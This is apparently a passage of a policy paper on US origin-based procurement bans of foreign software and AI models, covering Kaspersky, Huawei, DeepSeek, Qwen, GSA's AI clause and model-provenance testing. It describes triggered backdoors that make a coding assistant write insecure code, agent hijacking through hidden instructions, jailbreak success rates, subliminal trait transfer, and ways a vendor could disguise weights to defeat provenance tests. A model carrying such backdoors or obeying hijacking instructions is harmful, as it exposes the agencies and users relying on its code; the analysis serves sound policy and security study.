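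In November 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the ban on Kaspersky software was not a punishment. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, called it "prophylactic, not punitive". The court mainly asked whether the ban burdened Kaspersky so disproportionately that its security purpose must be a pretext. It decided that Congress could remove a risk without waiting for provable harm, and noted that everyone outside the government could still buy the software at that time.

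Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure, such as a ban with an expiry date, a requirement that the company leave Russia, or ordinary debarment. The court replied that an expiry date would have protected the government less well, that leaving Russia would also have been a heavy burden on the company, and that debarment applies only to future contracts, so it would have left the installed copies in place.

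The ruling establishes that Congress may act on a risk like this one, but not that Kaspersky was dangerous. The judges dismissed the case early, before the evidence was tested at trial. They also dismissed Kaspersky's separate challenge to the directive, because the statute would have kept the company out anyway. So no court decided whether Homeland Security's evidence was good enough.

Huawei brought a similar case against Section 889 in Texas and lost in February 2020. In *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States*, Judge Amos Mazzant rejected its claims that the law was a bill of attainder, denied it due process and gave Congress powers that belong to the other branches. As in Kaspersky's case, he treated the ban as a decision about what the government buys, not a punishment.

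### The case for judging by origin

If a government can compel a supplier and wants a way into the customers' systems, it would do better to wait until the supplier has passed inspection and then order a backdoor added in a later update, perhaps during a crisis. Until then, the supplier's code is as clean as anyone else's, so a buyer who finds clean code learns almost nothing about whether the supplier can be compelled.

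A government may exploit a supplier's access even if the supplier is sincere when it opens its code. One expert told Congress in 2017 that Russia could use Kaspersky's access without the company's "willful complicity". A promise from the company, or even a good record over many years, can't rule this out.

The buyer could inspect every update before installing it, but many updates fix security holes, which stay open during the inspection. The supplier's legal position usually changes much more slowly than its software, and the buyer can check that position without reading code.

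This is a strong argument, particularly when the buyer can easily switch suppliers. In September 2017, federal agencies' active Kaspersky licences were worth less than $54,000 in total, so even a modest risk justified dropping them. Britain had Huawei equipment throughout its telephone networks and would have paid far more to replace it, which made inspection more attractive.

The argument doesn't show that suppliers from friendly countries are safe, though. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, which supplied several federal departments and, as an American company, would have passed any test based on nationality.

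### The companies' reply

Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied having inappropriate ties with any government and called the allegations "completely unfounded". In its lawsuit, Kaspersky Lab (2018) added that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. Huawei made a similar point about backdoors.

The companies are right that nobody has publicly shown either of them planting a backdoor on a government's orders. Duke also relied on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess. In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. Kaspersky said its program had flagged the files as malware in the normal way and it had deleted its copy. Even if the newspaper was right, the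 hackers needed only the program's ordinary ability to search for files.

The government's case was about what Russia or China could make a company do later, so the absence of a known backdoor doesn't rebut it. But the companies' complaint about nationality is harder to dismiss. If clean code, independent audits and years of good behaviour can never count in a supplier's favour, then the decision depends only on its home country.

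Kaspersky told the appeals court that Congress should have written a general rule covering any cybersecurity company that gives information to Russian intelligence, does business in Russia or has servers there. The court answered that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's ties as different in kind and deal with the most urgent threat first, which is enough to make the law constitutional. As security policy, Kaspersky's suggestion was better than the statute in one respect, because it would also have covered the next company with the same exposure to Russia.

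### What inspectors can and cannot establish

Inspection works well for establishing facts about a particular version of a product. In 2019 the Banbury engineers found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks, then found that Huawei's repair had introduced another major problem. They checked the code again after Huawei rewrote part of it in 2020. A ban on Huawei would have kept those flaws out of Britain, but not similar ones in a competitor's equipment. Britain had no equivalent centre for Huawei's main rivals, so the reports can't show whether those rivals' code was any better.

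Inspectors could not tell why a programmer had written a bad line of code, what the next update would contain, or what a company would do with data on its own servers. More engineers would have helped with the flaws but not much with these questions, because the answers depend more on people and governments than on code.

A buyer who keeps a copy of an AI model's weights can easily check that the file has not changed since the inspection, so the argument about later updates applies mainly to models that the supplier runs or keeps updating. But nobody can yet read weights as the Banbury engineers read source code, so an inspector has to rely largely on testing how the model behaves.

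## Rules that apply origin tests to AI models

The US government has banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek by name from federal systems since December 2025, without waiting for better ways to test AI models. It earlier banned Kaspersky and Huawei in much the same way. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them, train them further and sell the result under another name. A model made this way, or by training on another model's outputs, is a derived model. The new rules differ in how they treat derived models, and contractors must again do most of the checking.

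### The Defense Department's ban

Section 1532 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices, and gave contractors the same 30 days to stop using it in their work for the department. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek or its Chinese parent company, High Flyer. It also covers AI from any company that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent.

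Congress was less strict with other developers. It defined a wider group of "covered" AI companies, which includes any based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and any on certain government blacklists. But it only required the Secretary of Defense to "consider" excluding AI from companies in this group that he thinks pose a risk to national security. Contractors may keep using that AI unless he excludes it. Summaries of the law tend to omit this. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, both describe a ban on AI from all four countries.

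Section 1532 doesn't require contractors to sign a statement, search for DeepSeek products or report any they find, and it makes nobody responsible for checking. Even the Kaspersky ban had a clause requiring reports. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), the July version of its supply chain rules, prescribes clauses on Chinese telecommunications equipment and Chinese military companies but none for Section 1532. The law also doesn't specify how thoroughly contractors must look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use, though Freshfields, a law firm, warns that they will have to do so.

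The ban is also narrower than Part B of Section 889, because a defense contractor's staff may still use DeepSeek for unrelated work.

A separate defense rule may eventually cover Alibaba's popular Qwen models. Alibaba is on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies, and since June 30, 2026, the department may not sign new contracts with listed companies. On June 30, 2027, the ban will extend to goods and services that include a listed company's products, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Alibaba is challenging its treatment in court. In July a judge temporarily suspended a related ban on companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba, but the department told its contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

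### The DeepSeek exclusion orders

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets officials ban a supplier without new legislation. They first used it in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence each issued an order against DeepSeek.

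Homeland Security's order covers civilian agencies. It took effect on July 24, almost three months before the department published it in the Federal Register. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, as they do under Section 889, into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in its contracts. They must report any they find within three business days. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, oversees how agencies carry out the order, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

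The order covers DeepSeek's own products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that the quoted words appear in the instruction to remove products but not in the ban on buying them. Read literally, the order would let an agency buy such a third-party product and then require the agency to delete it. The department surely meant the ban on buying to cover both kinds of product. Reuters understood it that way in a report carried by The Straits Times, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, and Wiley advises contractors on the same basis.

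The department's published reasons fit DeepSeek's own apps much better than its weights. It said that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it, and that federal employees' prompts could end up there. But a copy of the weights on an American server sends nothing to China unless someone connects it. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but according to IBTimes UK, the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

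Members of Congress had wanted a ban since early 2025. Representative Josh Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire", according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), and Representative Darin LaHood warned against letting a Chinese company obtain sensitive government data. A Senate bill, S. 765, would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer. The bill therefore addresses the lawmakers' concern about data better than the order does, but it probably wouldn't cover DeepSeek's weights inside another company's product.

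### GSA's "American AI" clause

In March 2026 GSA proposed a much wider origin test. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", so it would have barred French models as well as Chinese ones.

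GSA didn't explain what counted as a component. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that American AI companies routinely employ developers overseas, train on foreign data and build on open-source software from international communities. Under a strict reading of "component", probably few large AI models, if any, would have passed.

The draft also made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been vouching for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, although its only relationship with that provider was an online agreement it could not negotiate.

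GSA withdrew the ban on foreign components in June. The second draft instead told contractors to "maximize" their use of models developed, managed and operated by US-incorporated companies, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor's own back-office use of AI is generally exempt.

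The final clause still favours American models. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must maximize their use of systems developed and run in the United States and protected from foreign government control. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its rules. They must make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that they can show they have done so with the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit documents.

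Unlike the other rules, GSA's clause also lets the government test a model's behaviour, though it doesn't require testing. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

### One coding assistant, several answers

Suppose an American company sells a federal agency a coding assistant built on a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The company downloaded the model, trained it further on examples of good code, and runs it on servers in Virginia. The Chinese developer has no contract with the company, receives no data and cannot update the company's copy.

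If the original model came from DeepSeek and the customer is the Defense Department, whether the assistant is banned depends on who "developed" its model. If the vendor left DeepSeek's file unchanged and added a small second file of adjustments, a common and cheap way to train a model further, the assistant still runs on DeepSeek's own weights and Section 1532 bans it. If the vendor's training altered all the weights, the vendor could argue that it had developed a new model. The ban also covers successors, but only those that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed, so the outcome would still depend on who developed the model. A cautious lawyer would tell the vendor to assume that the ban applies, since most of what the model can do came from DeepSeek.

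Homeland Security's order covers the assistant at civilian agencies regardless of how the vendor trained it, because the vendor used DeepSeek's model to develop it. The Pentagon's and intelligence director's orders are narrower, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), and one difference is the civilian order's language on third-party products. The same assistant could therefore be clearly banned at the Department of Agriculture but only arguably banned at the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon holds more secret information.

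If the vendor started from Alibaba's Qwen instead, the civilian order doesn't apply. Section 1532 doesn't ban the assistant either, unless the Secretary of Defense has decided to exclude Alibaba's AI. The 2027 ban on products from Chinese military companies might cover the assistant, since it includes something Alibaba developed. But that law exempts "components", according to the America First Policy Institute's *The Federal Government's Ongoing Reliance on Chinese Technology Must End*, and a base model inside a finished product looks very much like one. Holland & Knight was unsure how far down the supply chain the Defense Department's rules would go.

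The vendor might pass the military company rule because the Chinese model is a component of its assistant, but Section 889's wording would count against it for the same reason if it applied to AI. Section 889 currently covers only telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. If Congress extended it to AI and added both Chinese developers to its list, the ban would apply wherever their models were a "substantial or essential component" of a system, meaning one necessary for it to work properly. The assistant couldn't write code without its base model, so it would be banned.

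Section 889's component wording would allow the product if the vendor had started from an American model and used DeepSeek only to write training examples, because the product would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. Homeland Security's phrase "developed using" would probably still cover it. That phrase sets no minimum amount of use, so read literally it could even cover ordinary payroll software if one programmer had asked DeepSeek for help with it.

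| Rule | DeepSeek's weights, trained further | Alibaba's weights, trained further | American weights, trained on DeepSeek's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (defense contracts) | Probably banned | Allowed unless the Secretary excludes Alibaba's AI | Probably allowed |
| Homeland Security order (civilian agencies) | Banned | Allowed | Probably banned |
| GSA's March draft (withdrawn) | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
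| GSA's final clause | Allowed, with disclosures | Allowed, with disclosures | Allowed, with disclosures |
| Section 889's component wording, if extended to both developers' AI | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

GSA's final clause doesn't override the other rules, so the DeepSeek version would still be banned at civilian agencies. For the Qwen version, the vendor would have to explain why it hadn't chosen an American model, and might have to disclose that Alibaba had adapted Qwen to China's rules on what chatbots may say. FedScoop reports that contractors needn't pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Models with only published weights get no such exception. It isn't clear what the lack of an exception means for Alibaba, which is not a subcontractor here and never handles the agency's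 data.

In this example the vendor knows what it downloaded, so a reasonable inquiry would give the right answer. A reseller that buys the finished assistant may have no record of the base model, which would put it in the same position as a contractor with a relabelled camera.

### How to treat a foreign model

Supporters of longer lists of banned suppliers use the same argument about Chinese law that underlies Section 889. The America First Policy Institute, writing about Chinese technology in general, applies it to every Chinese company, which in AI would include many developers besides DeepSeek. CyberScoop notes that the civilian order leaves out Moonshot AI and Alibaba, whose open-weight models also worry security officials. A wider ban would be easy to apply to openly Chinese products, because an official can look up a developer's nationality in minutes. Agencies would also lose little,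 because they can buy American models that are at least as good.

The main objection is that a developer that has only published a model file cannot send out updates or access users' computers, as Kaspersky could. It could have planted a backdoor before publication, but so could a developer in any other country. The institute also lists 19 existing restrictions on Chinese technology and complains that Chinese products still get through, which weakens the case for adding another.

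Others would accept foreign weights if they run on machines the buyer controls. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews came close to this position when he told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to exempt developers of open-weight models who don't host services. Neither was defending Chinese models in particular, and Nvidia profits when people run any model on its chips. But the argument is good, and it addresses most of Homeland Security's published concerns, because a model with no outside connection cannot send an employee's prompts to Hangzhou.

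However, a backdoor can do damage without contacting its maker. A coding assistant could put a subtle security hole in the code it writes whenever a prompt mentions a particular agency. Isolating the assistant's server wouldn't protect the agency, because the agency would install that code on its other systems.

A behavioural test would apply to every model, whoever made it. ACT asked GSA to replace its "absolute" wording on foreign components with a risk-based standard modelled on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That standard would let an agency judge a model on more than its nationality, though ACT wasn't quite asking for testing. It would also subject American models to the same scrutiny, which origin tests don't. An agency that tested coding assistants for insecure code would benefit even if every flaw it found was accidental. But a tester who doesn't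 know a backdoor's trigger may never set it off, so a clean result could be very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

The last option is to require vendors to disclose a model's full ancestry, including its base model and any other models whose outputs helped train it. No current rule requires all of this. GSA's March draft would have given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to name every AI system they used on it. A White House budget office memo, M-26-04, can require vendors to reveal changes they make to another company's model, such as further training and filters, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memo's main purpose is to keep ideological bias out of AI. The budget office also asks agencies to treat the memo's requirements as material to payment, which would help the government in a False Claims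 Act case.

A record of a model's ancestry would be most useful after someone discovered a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, for example, agencies could look up which of their products descended from it. Disclosure also wouldn't require agencies to decide in advance which countries to distrust, and they could combine it with any of the other approaches.

But vendors can disclose only what they know. The Pentagon's own template says that the information available "will vary depending on the contractor's role" in the supply chain. Some disclosures would also be hard to interpret. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek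 Products* (2026). An accurate statement of a DeepSeek model's origins might therefore list several American models, and a contracting officer would have to decide whether that made it less of a risk.

### The designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's safety restrictions, and the company refused. The government then removed Anthropic from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule. By late October, according to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, presumably after losing before a smaller panel.

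The department could argue that it can't depend on a supplier whose restrictions might stop a system from working during an operation. That is a reasonable ground for choosing a different supplier, but it is less clear that it amounts to a supply chain risk. One of the laws that let the department exclude suppliers defines that term as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The same law requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and declining to buy the product seems to be a less intrusive measure.

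Whatever the courts decide, the government excluded an AI developer for reasons unrelated to foreign origin or hidden behaviour. GSA's March draft would have applied the Pentagon's demand to other vendors by requiring that an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of its maker's discretionary policies. It also would have given the government a licence to use contractors' AI for any lawful purpose, but GSA scaled back that licence in June.

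### Whether agencies can examine what they buy

A right to test models is of little use unless agencies know how to use it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, including which contract terms on testing had worked. An agency negotiating testing rights may therefore be unable to draw on earlier purchases.

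GAO did not examine whether agencies could find a backdoor, and its 13 cases can't represent all federal purchases. But it picked Homeland Security and the Defense Department partly because they had relatively mature AI purchasing, so less experienced agencies are unlikely to be doing better. Officials told GAO that they buy AI as a service, meaning the vendor supplies the AI's outputs on an ongoing basis. If the vendor keeps the weights on its own servers, the agency can test only what the vendor lets it reach, and the vendor can change the model after the test. GSA's final clause requires contractors to report material changes, but the agency has to rely on contractors to do so.

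GAO recommended that all four agencies require their staff to collect these lessons, and all four agreed. The White House budget office had already told agencies to share them through an online repository that GSA built, but GSA officials told GAO they weren't ready to contribute to it.

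## Whether a model's origin can be traced and what it predicts

An origin test is useful only if buyers can find out where a model came from and use that to predict what it will do. A tester who has a model's weights can often identify the model it was derived from, but buyers rarely have the weights. Origin predicts political censorship quite well, but is much worse at predicting whether a model writes secure code or stays within its instructions.

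### Five meanings of origin

A camera normally has one manufacturer, even if the label doesn't name it. An AI model has at least five things that someone could call its origin, and they can be tied to different countries.

| Meaning of origin | What it mainly affects | How a buyer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that releases or sells the model | Who might receive a government's orders, and who is liable | Company records |
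| The base model | Most of the model's abilities, and any backdoor already in the weights | Comparing weights |
| The training data | Knowledge, opinions and habits | Mostly the developer's word |
| Other models whose outputs it learned from | Habits and opinions copied from those models | The developer's word, and sometimes clues in its answers |
| The host, whose computers run it | Who sees users' prompts, and who can replace the model | The hosting contract and network records |

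DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B is a smaller relative of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made and released it by training Llama, a base model from the American company Meta, on answers that R1 had written. Anyone can download it and run it in the United States. It would count as American under a rule based on the origin of the base model, but Chinese under one based on the company that released it.

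*DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes much the same accusation against DeepSeek as the federal agencies did, so R1 itself may have learned partly from American models.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 the American coding-tool company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi in it and pressed the company for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder added the Kimi connection to its article *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) in an update on March 21.

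Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, Kimi, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The company's figure doesn't show how Chinese the model is, because Cursor's training may have mostly sharpened abilities that Kimi already had, or it may have changed the model a great deal.

Cursor kept the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5. By then it had described its training method in a paper, but it still hadn't disclosed what further data it used, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

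This closely resembles the sale of white-labelled cameras. The buyer sees an American brand and an American invoice, and a contractor searching its records in early March would have found no mention of Moonshot. Users found out from a name left in the software, much as Aventura's customers noticed Chinese markings on circuit boards. A developer can delete a name far more easily than a camera seller can redesign a circuit board, so the next company that wants to hide its base model probably won't leave the name in.

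Cursor's case differs from that of a relabelled Hikvision camera, which is the same device with another logo. Cursor had done substantial work of its own, and Moonshot had published its weights for others to use. Nobody has shown that Cursor broke a federal rule, and the US ban on DeepSeek products at civilian agencies doesn't cover Moonshot.

One case can't show how often developers build on another model without disclosing it, but they have plenty of opportunity to do so. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that US companies increasingly customise Chinese models or train new ones on their outputs.

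### Recognising a model's ancestors

Developers start training a new model from random weights, so two models that started separately end up with weights that do not particularly resemble each other, even if both learned from the same data. Further training of an existing model usually changes its weights only slightly. A tester who has both models' weights can therefore check whether they are more alike than chance would explain.

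To measure how likely a resemblance is to arise by chance, the tester can make 999 scrambled copies of the model, reordering its internal units in ways that don't change its answers. If the model is unrelated to the suspected ancestor, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the original will resemble that ancestor more closely than every scrambled copy does.

Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues used this method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The method worked even when one model of a pair had been trained much further. A dishonest vendor could defeat it by reordering the model's units or changing its structure, so the researchers designed a second test that matches units by how they react to the same text. This test still worked against such disguises, but it doesn't give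 an exact false alarm rate.

A tester who doesn't have a model's weights has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether two models given the same prompts agreed more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs that the test flagged were parent and descendant. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants. The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters (individual weights). DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so the error rates for products like Composer could be quite different.

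Models should be easier to trace than cameras in one respect, because a laboratory could download every published Chinese model for reference and compare a vendor's weights against each one. IPVM had to buy and dismantle cameras to do the equivalent. But agencies usually buy AI as a service and never receive the weights. To get a reliable answer, an agency would have to make the vendor give its weights to an independent tester, and no current federal rule requires that.

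Comparing weights also identifies only the base model. If an American company trains an American model on DeepSeek's answers, the resulting weights will look like those of any other descendant of the American model. Homeland Security's order probably covers such a product, but a weight comparison wouldn't flag it. Asking the model what it is wouldn't help much either, because a model trained on another's outputs may give the other model's name.

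### What passes from one model to another

A model derived from another doesn't necessarily behave like the original. Three results on training a model on another model's outputs seem to conflict, and they differ in important ways.

The strangest example is "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produced unrelated material, like long sequences of numbers, that never mentioned cats. When they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, it sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design and lists the models in which researchers have seen the effect, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model from Google.

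The effect depended on the two models sharing a base. When Cloud and colleagues paired a teacher with a student from a different base, the trait generally didn't pass to the student. Their mathematical explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. This isn't guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

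The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training only a small file of adjustments. If that is right, subliminal learning is a narrower danger than it first appeared, though many vendors use LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customer training service works, so the original results on its models are hard to interpret.

For an origin test, the combination of base model and teacher therefore matters. If a vendor trains a Qwen model on numbers or code from another Qwen model, the trained model might pick up a trait that no filter could find in the data. This particular effect should be fairly unlikely if the vendor trains an American model on the same data.

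Tracing a model's base can miss habits the model acquired through ordinary copying. The smaller, Llama-based DeepSeek model has a different base from R1, but it learned from R1's written answers and acquired R1's habits. When the security company CrowdStrike tested both models for political bias in their code, the smaller one often showed even more extreme bias than R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's political censorship transfers to models trained on its outputs.

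CTGT, a company in San Francisco, found the opposite. It trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence they existed. CTGT's model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT built its model for financial work, so perhaps few of the outputs it used touched on politics. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells customised models, though Semafor reports that these don't use Chinese models.

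Developers can also remove inherited behaviour on purpose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes teams that trained R1 further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. Their versions refused less often and still reasoned well. Other teams reduced the censorship by editing or removing the weights most associated with it.

If a model is derived from a Chinese one, that is a reason to check it for Chinese censorship. Whether any censorship remains depends on how the later developer changed the model.

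### US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, published the best-known comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with partners.

DeepSeek's models did worse than American frontier models on security tests. One test measured agent hijacking, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads while it works through tasks such as handling email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak,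 a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results came from one company's models, so they can hardly support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

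Later tests suggest that the hijacking problem wasn't a fixed property of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a new open-weight model from a Beijing company. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, choosing the most effective one for each model and situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks eventually succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

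GLM-5.2's safety rules were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports from a joint British and American evaluation that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 also assisted with exploits and offensive hacking.

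CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the closed American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might apply to its online service. It tested the American models as the public receives them, with the developers' extra filters switched on. CAISI notes that results from Z.ai's own service could differ. The comparison was fair for an agency that plans to run the weights itself, but some of the gap may come from the American developers' filters rather than the models.

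Findings of this kind also go out of date quickly. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The following spring it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. The second evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed its hijacking problem.

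### Insecure code and political prompts

Buyers can see when a model resists attackers poorly, and they can plan for it. A model that writes worse code for particular customers would be much more worrying, and two companies have looked for this behavior.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the first test. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 combinations with each task, five times each, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model scored the answers for security. Compared with a person's scores for 85 of the answers, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

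R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking examples. The arithmetic supports this. Fifty tasks sent five times make 250 answers per combination, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 in the baseline. In any single comparison, a rise that large would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But with 120 combinations to choose from, one or two such rises would be likely even if the phrases had no effect. The better evidence of an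 effect is that the significant results involved Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects that Chinese censors care about, and that pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes trying to repeat the result with several kinds of prompt, including one about a water company with Falun Gong ties. None had a clear effect. This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding, because in one of the experiments the grader marked 85 percent of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for it to get worse. The post also says that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details. The finding remains plausible but unconfirmed for R1.

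Booz Allen Hamilton, a large federal contractor, ran a similar test on newer models in May 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen asked each model to build an administrator's console, first without naming a customer and then for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130 percent worse for vulnerabilities when the customer was the government. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also got worse, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude improved by 18 percent.

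Booz Allen concluded that country of origin affects code quality and recommended blocking Chinese models from government use. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that Kimi, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models in the study. A buyer choosing on these results alone would therefore have picked Kimi. The study also included only one American model, Claude, so it can't separate what is typical of American models from what is particular to Claude.

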